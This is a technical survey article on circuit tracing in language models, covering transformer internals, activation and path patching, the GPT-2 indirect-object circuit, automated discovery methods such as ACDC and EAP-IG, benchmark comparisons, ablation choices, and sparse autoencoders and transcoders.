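# Circuit tracing in language models: how it works and how far it reaches

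## Transformers, features and circuits

Circuit tracing is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a given output, and how those parts affect one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. These methods are needed because engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Testing the finished model's answers doesn't fully show how it works, because two models with identical answers may compute them in quite different ways.

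Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. But the central ideas are slightly older than their use on language and are easiest to understand with pictures.

### Features and circuits in a vision model

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, one neuron at a time. A neuron is a unit that computes one number, its activation, from a weighted sum of its inputs. In an early layer, they found neurons whose activation rose when a curve with a radius of about 60 pixels appeared in a particular orientation, with related neurons covering the other orientations. They then examined the weights feeding these neurons from simpler curve detectors earlier in the network. The positive weights followed the shape of the curve, so a small curve in a similar orientation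 anywhere along it raised the activation, while a small curve in the opposing orientation lowered it. As a check, they set all the weights by hand to implement the algorithm they believed they had found, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

A feature is a property of the input or the coming output that a model represents internally, such as "curve in this orientation". Researchers measure it as the activation of a neuron or another learned unit. A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. The curve circuit covers only two layers. Another circuit, which recognises dogs' heads, spans four layers and has mirrored pathways for heads facing left and right. These pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues also conjectured that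 analogous features and circuits form in different models, but admitted that their evidence for this was anecdotal.

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. One proposed explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons and using each neuron for many features. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and because features that seldom occur together can share neurons with little interference. Olah and colleagues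 saw an apparent case in InceptionV1, where one layer had a clean car-detecting neuron and the next spread the car feature over neurons that mainly detected dogs. Researchers still disagree about how far superposition explains what happens inside language models.

### One token's path through a transformer

Vision networks of that kind have nothing like an attention head, so applying the approach to language models required a new description of the network. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) supplied one in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and later circuit work has largely kept their vocabulary. That vocabulary is easiest to understand by following a single token through the model, for example in the text "keep it in", where a good next word is "mind".

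A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in the models Elhage and colleagues studied). An embedding matrix assigns the token "in" a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Writing *h* for the vector, a standard layer performs two steps:

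h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Both steps add to the vector rather than overwrite it, so the final vector is the sum of the original embedding and every layer's contributions. Tracing depends on this because it lets a researcher ask how much each part contributed to the sum. A part can still cancel earlier information by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this.

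Layers read from the stream and write to it through linear operations, that is, multiplications by a matrix. Multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a later one therefore gives the fixed strength of the link between them, however many layers lie in between. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Transformers also rescale the vector each time a layer reads it, a step known as layer normalisation. The scaling factor depends on the input, so virtual weights give the strength of a link only up to that factor.

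So far the vector at "in" contains information only about "in". Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. Each layer has several, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head performs two largely separate computations.

The QK circuit ("query-key") decides which positions the head attends to. For the current position *i* and each position *j* up to and including it, the head computes a score,

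score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual vectors at the two positions and W_QK is a learned matrix. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights Aᵢⱼ that add up to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

The OV circuit ("output-value") decides what information the head moves. A second learned matrix, W_OV, transforms the vector at each source position, and the head adds the weighted total to the stream at position *i*:

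output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

In a one-layer model, a head's QK half can learn to attend from "in" back to an earlier "keep", while its OV half raises the score of "mind" whenever the head attends to "keep". The same head may also help with "keep … at bay". But the OV half depends only on the source token, "keep", so it raises "mind" and "bay" together, and the model also gives extra probability to "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in their one-layer models, and the split between the QK and OV halves explains them.

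The split also allows a technique that later tracing methods rely on. A researcher runs the model once, records every attention pattern, then runs it again with the patterns frozen at those values. In a model that has only attention layers, this makes the output scores a linear function of the input tokens, so the researcher can divide the scores exactly among those tokens. This method can't explain why the heads attended where they did, because it takes the attention patterns as given.

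After attention comes the MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately:

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ maps the vector onto a larger set of neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream. The function σ is nonlinear (a common choice sets negative values to zero), b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and W₂ turns the neurons' activations back into a vector for the stream. According to Barez and colleagues, MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts, while attention mostly routes information between positions. The nonlinearity makes tracing harder because one can no longer multiply weights straight through the layer. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues mostly set MLP layers aside and worked with attention-only models of at most two layers. In these models they discovered induction heads, which continue a sequence that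 appeared earlier in the text. Leaving out MLP layers was a large simplification, since they hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and GPT-3, the large model of the time, has 96 layers of each kind.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at "in" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system either picks the most likely token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Here, the token should be "mind". The system then appends the new token to the text and repeats the whole computation to produce the next one.

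### What a circuit claim asserts

A claim about a circuit is a claim that certain parts of a model, connected in a certain way, cause a certain output. For example, the claim that a model names a state capital by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin requires that the model represent Texas, that the Dallas feature feed the Texas feature, and that the Texas feature push the answer towards Austin. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A feature may be active without affecting the output, and two features may both affect the output without either feeding the other.

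In practice researchers often settle for something more operational. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, define a circuit as a sparse subgraph, a small selection of the model's components and connections, that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Barez and colleagues describe two complementary measurements. Necessity asks how much performance disappears when researchers ablate the circuit, meaning that they remove its contribution or replace it with a neutral value:

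necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ full performance)

Sufficiency reverses the operation, and neutralises everything outside the circuit:

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit intact ÷ full performance

Suppose a model scores 90% on a task, 18% with the circuit ablated and 72% with only the circuit left. The circuit's necessity and sufficiency are then both 0.8. Barez and colleagues report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that they typically explain 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. A good circuit can therefore leave a fifth or more of the behaviour unexplained.

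The claim also needs a stated scope. A circuit may describe how the model performs a task or only how it arrived at its next token on one prompt. For a task, researchers define a dataset of prompts and average the importance of each part over all of them. Olah and colleagues argued that circuit claims are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They acknowledged that each claim covers far less than the behaviour of the whole model, but hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about the whole model down into statements about circuits.

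### Six distances

Whether that hope is realistic depends on how far a circuit claim extends in each of several directions.

Within a single run of the model, a circuit can extend across layers and across token positions. Every layer writes to the same residual stream, so a component in an early layer can act directly on one in a late layer. But the stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one, and all of them have to pass information through it. A link between token positions, such as from a name early in a document to a word pages later that depends on it, has to pass through attention heads, possibly several in succession.

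*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on variants of the same task that differed only in surface features and kept the same relation between input and output. Circuits found on one variant often failed on another. One of the tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. In all three models tested, some pairs of variants of this task had circuits that each failed to explain the model's behaviour on the other variant. The fact that two sets of prompts belong to the same named task therefore seems to be weak evidence that the model uses the same mechanism for both.

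Model size also limits how far a circuit finding generalizes. The attention-only models of 2021 had at most two layers, and a mechanism that researchers can describe completely at that scale may be one of many in a larger network. Training is another limit, because each update changes the weights, and a circuit found in one checkpoint (a saved version of a model) may not exist in the next.

A model's behaviour usually spans many generated tokens, but Barez and colleagues note that most circuit-discovery methods identify the computation behind one specific token. An answer of 500 tokens involves 500 such computations, each taking the earlier results as input.

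### Two senses of stability

Several of these distances raise questions about stability, which can mean two things that are easy to confuse. Circuit stability means that researchers find the same circuit when the prompts, the data, the discovery method or the training checkpoint changes. Behavioural stability means that the model keeps behaving the same way when something disturbs its internals, its input or its own earlier output.

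Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, formally defines circuit stability. Sun measures how much performance changes when each connection in the model is ablated on its own, and calls the full list of these values a "soft circuit". Sun compares two subtasks by ranking the connections in each soft circuit by importance and correlating the rankings. A model is stable on a task, at a threshold ε, if the average similarity between the soft circuits of randomly drawn subtasks exceeds ε for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

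Sun applied this to addition in Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters and more than 79,000 connections by this count. Sun divided the problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. At a similarity of 0.6, the subtasks fell into roughly five families, and problems with the longer number first landed in a different family from those with the longer number second. Swapping the lengths of the operands also changed the model's accuracy by more than 20% in some cases, although order doesn't matter in addition. The evidence is a correlation in a single model, but the circuits and the accuracy both varied with the order of the operand lengths, as one would expect if the model had never learned one general procedure for adding.

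In other cases, the extracted circuit changes even though the computation apparently stays the same. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a copying task in which the model, given A B C D … A B C, should produce D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. The resulting circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens, yet connections found only with one group of tokens worked broadly on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions from the same group of tokens gave different circuits. The discovery method seems to pick one of many interchangeable subgraphs each time, so a changed circuit does not by itself show that the mechanism has changed, let alone the behaviour. The same procedure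 can detect some real differences, since it separated two mechanisms in small transformers trained to use both. However, it worked with connections between whole components, so it could have missed specialisation among the features inside them.

Better procedures can reduce some of this variation. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a method, tested on image classification, whose results barely depend on the random seed. Over 40 runs on each of 100 image classes, the circuits from any two runs overlapped by 97% on average. This repeatability does not mean that the circuit is the only valid one.

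A model's behaviour can hold steady while its internals change considerably. One reason is self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers ablate earlier ones. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers also correct each other several times on nearly every token in ordinary runs, with nothing ablated. When researchers test a circuit, removing a component that was contributing may therefore barely change the output. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies recovery from corrupted input text, where the model's internals are intact. The model's own output can also disturb it, since a wrong token early in an answer becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

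An unchanged answer is therefore a poor guide to what happened inside the model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied six kinds of disturbance, including substituted and shuffled tokens, to four GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models. They measured the effects on the output and on the geometry of the internal vectors, and in GPT-2 also on individual attention heads. Each kind of disturbance produced a distinct pattern in these measurements, which the output measurements alone did not fully capture.

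## Locating components by intervention

A model's answers are a poor guide to what happens inside it, so researchers change its internals and measure how the answers change. Whole attention heads and MLP layers are the easiest parts to change, because each adds a single vector to the residual stream. GPT-2 small, on which researchers tried out many of these techniques, has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, few enough to test one by one.

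### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a component's effect by copying its activation from one run of the model into another. It needs two prompts that differ in one crucial respect. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Sally", so that the sentence no longer favours Mary over John. The procedure is then:

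1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one head's output with the stored value from the corrupted run. Everything after that head recomputes as usual.
4. Subtract the new logit difference from the original one.

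Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. If overwriting a head lowers the difference to 2.1, the head's effect is 1.4, or 40% of the gap between the prompts. If overwriting another head leaves the difference at 3.5, that head has no measurable effect here. If overwriting a third raises it to 4.2, the effect is −0.7, which means that the head normally lowers the right answer's logit relative to the wrong one's. Researchers use the logit difference because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

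The copying can also go the other way, from the clean run into the corrupted one, to see which components restore the right answer. The two directions can give different results. If two heads both supply the name and either is enough, corrupting one changes nothing, while restoring one brings the answer back.

### What to put in place of an activation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists several ways to remove a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros. Noise ablation adds random noise to the token embeddings and uses the resulting activations. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts. Resample ablation uses its activation on one other prompt, so it is the same as activation patching, which copies from a corrupted run.

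Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it is arbitrary. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, so they can malfunction when it disappears, even if the head carried nothing relevant to the task. Mean ablation avoids this by removing only the information that varies across the reference prompts, so the choice of prompts matters. If every reference sentence repeats a name, the average still contains the fact that some name occurs twice, which is half the solution to the Mary-and-John problem. Some researchers also object that the average may be a vector the model never produces. Resampling avoids this by using a value from a real input.

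Another drawback of patching a whole head is that every later component receives the altered output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect of one component on another. To test whether head A acts directly on head B, they first record all activations on both prompts. They then run the original prompt with A set to its value from the other prompt and every other head frozen at its original value, and save the input that B would have received. Finally, they run the original prompt again, give B the saved input and let everything after B recompute. Any change in the logit difference must come from A's effect on B, which cannot have passed through a third head but may have passed through MLP layers, because the method recomputes them.

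### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI), the task in the Mary-and-John example. They generated the sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. They made corrupted versions by filling the same templates with three unrelated names.

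A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. The researchers looked for its parts by working backwards from the output, first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | The word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
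| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Induction heads | 4 | The second "John" | Attend to the word after the first "John" and supply the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | The final "to" | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | 3 | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
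| Negative name-mover heads | 2 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover heads | 8 | The final "to" | Take over if the name movers are ablated |

The evidence for these roles varies in strength, but it is good for the name movers. These heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.59. When the researchers multiplied the vectors for various names by the heads' OV matrices, the same name came out among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

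The S-inhibition heads took more work to explain. They attend to the second "John", yet they somehow make the name movers avoid the first. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences in which the names, their positions or both had changed. The results fitted a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the name variable is 0 when the names are random. The S-inhibition heads thus pass on mainly the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. They get the position from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in those earlier heads lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads themselves, while changing only the names had less than 8% of that effect.

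The explanation leaves out the MLP layers. Ablating any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but ablating all the later ones together made the model fail, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate why.

### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit for faithfulness (here meaning sufficiency), completeness and minimality. To measure faithfulness, they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and compared the resulting average logit difference with the full model's. It was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

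A faithful circuit can still miss a lot. Imagine a model that contains two identical mechanisms, either of which suffices. A circuit with only one of them would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore requires that the circuit and the model also stay close when both lose the same heads. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the incompleteness score

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. There are far too many sets to try them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. But when the researchers searched for the worst sets by adding heads greedily, they found scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. The full model can evidently do much of the task by routes that the circuit lacks.

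Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would expose its contribution. With that set removed, removing the head itself changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference in every case. This threshold is low, and some heads barely met it.

A cruder circuit, tested for comparison, left out the negative and backup heads. It was at least as faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but did much worse on the random and class-by-class completeness tests, so judging by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

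The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made GPT-2 small give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. With a control sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

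### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of human effort. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) observed that most circuit-finding projects follow the same routine. Researchers choose a task with a dataset and a metric, decide how finely to divide the model, and then patch repeatedly to eliminate the parts that don't matter for the task. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the patching.

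ACDC treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them. It starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the output has moved from that of the full model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they match. If H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes the edge for good when

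KL(model, H without the edge) − KL(model, H) < τ

where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Each deletion stays in force during later tests, so the order of testing can affect the result, and Conmy and colleagues saw this happen in one case.

One test of ACDC used a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should choose a number above 17. The algorithm kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belonged to the circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. ACDC was less successful on IOI. When it optimised the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers, presumably because removing a head that makes the right answer less likely improves the score. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very low thresholds.

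ACDC is also slow, since each edge needs its own run of the model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate from calculus. If L is the metric and e is the activation that an edge carries, then to a first approximation

change in L ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

where the gradient ∂L/∂e, taken on the clean prompt, is the rate at which L changes with e. Suppose e is a single number that goes from 2.0 to 0.5, and the gradient is 0.4. The estimated change is then −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. For a vector, one does this for every entry and adds up the results.

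This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), needs three passes. A forward pass on each of the two prompts gives the output of every component, and one backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient at every component's input. Each edge's score is then a product of these stored values and needs no further passes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, so EAP takes far fewer passes than testing each edge separately.

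EAP loses accuracy because it estimates patching effects instead of measuring them. On a small model that completes Python function documentation, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation between the estimates and the true effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as they should have been. EAP nevertheless matched human-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. These comparisons depend on the human-found circuits being correct, and Conmy and colleagues had already warned that those circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack important ones.

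A straight-line estimate fails worst where the gradient on the clean prompt is close to zero. An attention weight near its maximum, for example, hardly responds to a small nudge, although a large change would move it. With KL divergence as the metric, EAP can't work at all, because the divergence is at its minimum on the unaltered model and every gradient is zero. Hanna and colleagues therefore averaged the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. With x and x′ as the clean and corrupted token embeddings, their score for the edge from u to v, known as EAP-IG, is

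score(u→v) = (u_corrupted − u_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂v at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 … m

Here ∂L/∂v is the gradient at the input of v. Five blends (m = 5) were enough, so the method is still cheap.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, circuits found by EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those found by EAP. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were useless until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had underestimated the importance of the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, and little else works without that edge. Neither method did well on IOI. With the logit difference as the metric, both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's estimates of the patching effects were not consistently more accurate than EAP's. It seems to find more faithful circuits because it ranks the few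 most important edges more accurately.

Other methods learn which edges to keep. They attach an adjustable weight to every edge and train these weights to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible. According to Barez and colleagues, the resulting circuits are usually sparser, but they depend on training settings such as the learning rate.

### How the methods compare

Most of these papers used their own tasks and scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, put the methods on a common footing with four tasks and fixed pairs of prompts. The largest of the models was Llama-3.1 8B, with eight billion parameters. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

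f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing and 1 means that it matches the model. They compute f at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so it rewards circuits that do the task well, even better than the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so it penalises a circuit that outperforms the model because it lacks the negative heads. Lower is better for CMD, and these are some of the results:

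| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | not run |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | not run |
| Attribution to whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

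EAP-IG did best on average over both measures. Exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, did worse than either on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples. More fundamentally, all three methods test each edge alone, but the effect of removing many edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

Circuits with more than 10% of the model's edges make up nine-tenths of the range of sizes under the curve, so a method can score close to zero even if its small circuits, the ones a person might hope to understand, are poor.

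Progress since then has been gradual. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight methods. They made notable gains, mainly by combining methods or regularising the search. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a change to EAP's backward pass that is meant to capture the effect of joint ablations. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) takes a geometric approach and reports scores comparable to EAP's and EAP-IG's. EAP and EAP-IG can still differ widely in faithfulness. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, EAP's circuit for matching entities with their attributes in a Qwen model had a faithfulness of 0.25, against 0.80 for EAP-IG's.

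### How the ablation changes the score

All these comparisons judge circuits with one kind of ablation, and a different kind can give a very different score. Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, whose 87% had come from mean-ablating whole heads at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% when they kept the token positions specific. Scores were lower when they used resampled values instead of means, or ablated at every position instead of specific ones. Some combinations scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one. Averaging the percentages of individual prompts also gave a much higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages. The 87% was itself an average over very uneven results, with a few prompts scoring in the tens of thousands of percent.

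Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so different results under different ablations need not be measurement noise. They show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so the edge is unnecessary. Three discovery algorithms that used resampling had appeared to fail when earlier researchers scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. All three were perfect when scored against the circuit for resample ablation. For IOI, zero ablation tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including the decision that a name should come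 next. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that decision intact, so it tests only the choice of name.

The same problem occurs in newer models. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a circuit-discovery toolkit, reports an IOI circuit that EAP-IG found in Llama-3.2-1B. The circuit contained 371 of the model's 528 components, yet its score fell from a perfect 1.00 to about 0.35 when everything outside it was replaced with zeros instead of patched activations. The same change lowered the score of a circuit of individual neurons, found with plain EAP, from 0.89 to −0.35. The choice of replacement also affects scores on the benchmark. EAP's distance score for IOI in GPT-2 small was 0.03 when it used counterfactual prompts to find the circuits and 0.29 when it used mean activations. Mueller and colleagues point out that the benchmark itself tests circuits with counterfactual prompts, which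 favours circuits found the same way.

No one has found an ablation that suits every purpose, so researchers now state their choices and keep them fixed. Miller and colleagues recommend matching the ablation to the circuit's specification, using edge ablations for a set of edges and position-specific ablations for a circuit that names positions. Mueller and colleagues fixed the counterfactual for every prompt in their benchmark because it largely defines the task. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a common practice of ranking edges with a fast attribution method, then confirming the highest-ranked ones with actual interventions. Researchers need to choose the metric with the same care. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) checks that its metric tracks the behaviour in question before using it to find a circuit.

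*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) has the most thorough controls in its comparison of EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a mask-based method. For each task and random seed, all four methods get the same 100 prompts, none of which appear in the evaluation. The paper matches the circuits for size and tests them with the same stored averages, token positions and draws of replacement activations. It keeps the circuits fixed when it changes the metric, so any change in the score comes from the metric alone.

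## Neurons and learned features as units

A circuit-discovery method can only return the kinds of parts the researcher gives it to search. If those parts are attention heads and whole MLP layers, a typical result is that MLP layer 5 affects MLP layer 8. Each of these layers has 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 small, so the result doesn't show what information passes between them or whether the same information passes on every prompt. The IOI circuit has this gap, since it gives the MLP layers no role.

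The obvious smaller unit is the neuron. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds its activation times a fixed vector (its column of the output matrix W₂) to the residual stream. Since neurons are the model's own parts, a circuit made of them involves no approximation of the model. But polysemantic neurons make such a circuit hard to read, and by 2023 much of the field had given up on them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The alternative was to train a second network with units that people would find easier to interpret.

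### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites one of the model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features chosen from a large learned set. For a vector x, taken for example from the residual stream, it computes

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a learned matrix called the encoder, b_pre and b_enc are learned constants, and g is a nonlinear function, traditionally one that sets negative values to zero. The result f is a list of feature activations that is longer than x, often many times longer. Training penalises activity, so nearly all entries of f are zero for any given x. A second matrix, the decoder, turns f back into an approximation of x. If the superposition hypothesis is right and the model stores many features in nearly perpendicular directions, an SAE could recover them as separate units.

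An SAE describes a vector but not how the model computed it. Suppose a "Dallas" feature is active before an MLP layer and a "Texas" feature is active after it. The layer's neurons carry out the step from one to the other, and because they are nonlinear, the effect of "Dallas" on "Texas" depends on everything else in the input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore consider SAEs a poor choice for circuits and use transcoders instead.

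A transcoder also has an encoder, a sparse list of features and a decoder, but it receives the input to an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Its features replace the layer's neurons, so the nonlinear step happens inside each feature, which activates only if its input exceeds a threshold. Once researchers freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation, everything between the output of one transcoder and the input of a later one is linear. They can then calculate the direct effect of one feature on another by multiplying, which makes attribution graphs possible.

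### Cross-layer transcoders

When each layer has its own transcoder, circuits can become longer than necessary because models often strengthen the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets each feature read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With the CLT, features in layer 1 replaced the whole chain.

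Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of the model's MLP there. The encoder computes the activations a_ℓ of the features that belong to layer ℓ:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The decoder then estimates the MLP output from the features of this layer and every earlier one:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

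The matrix W_dec,1→ℓ contains the vectors that layer-1 features write to layer ℓ, and the other matrices contain the corresponding vectors for features in later layers. For example, the estimate for layer 3 sums contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared difference between the estimated and the true outputs, added up over all layers:

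L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

The sparsity penalty discourages the CLT from using many features at once:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

In this formula, a_ℓ,i is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, and W_dec,ℓ,i consists of all the vectors that the feature writes, joined end to end. The researchers choose λ, which sets the weight of the penalty, and c, which sets its scale. The function tanh rises almost in proportion for small inputs and levels off at 1. If the product inside the brackets is 2, tanh gives 0.96, and doubling the product raises this only to 1.00. The penalty therefore comes close to counting active features, and does little to weaken the strong ones. Multiplying by the length of the written vectors prevents a CLT from reducing the penalty by shrinking every activation and enlarging the vectors to compensate.

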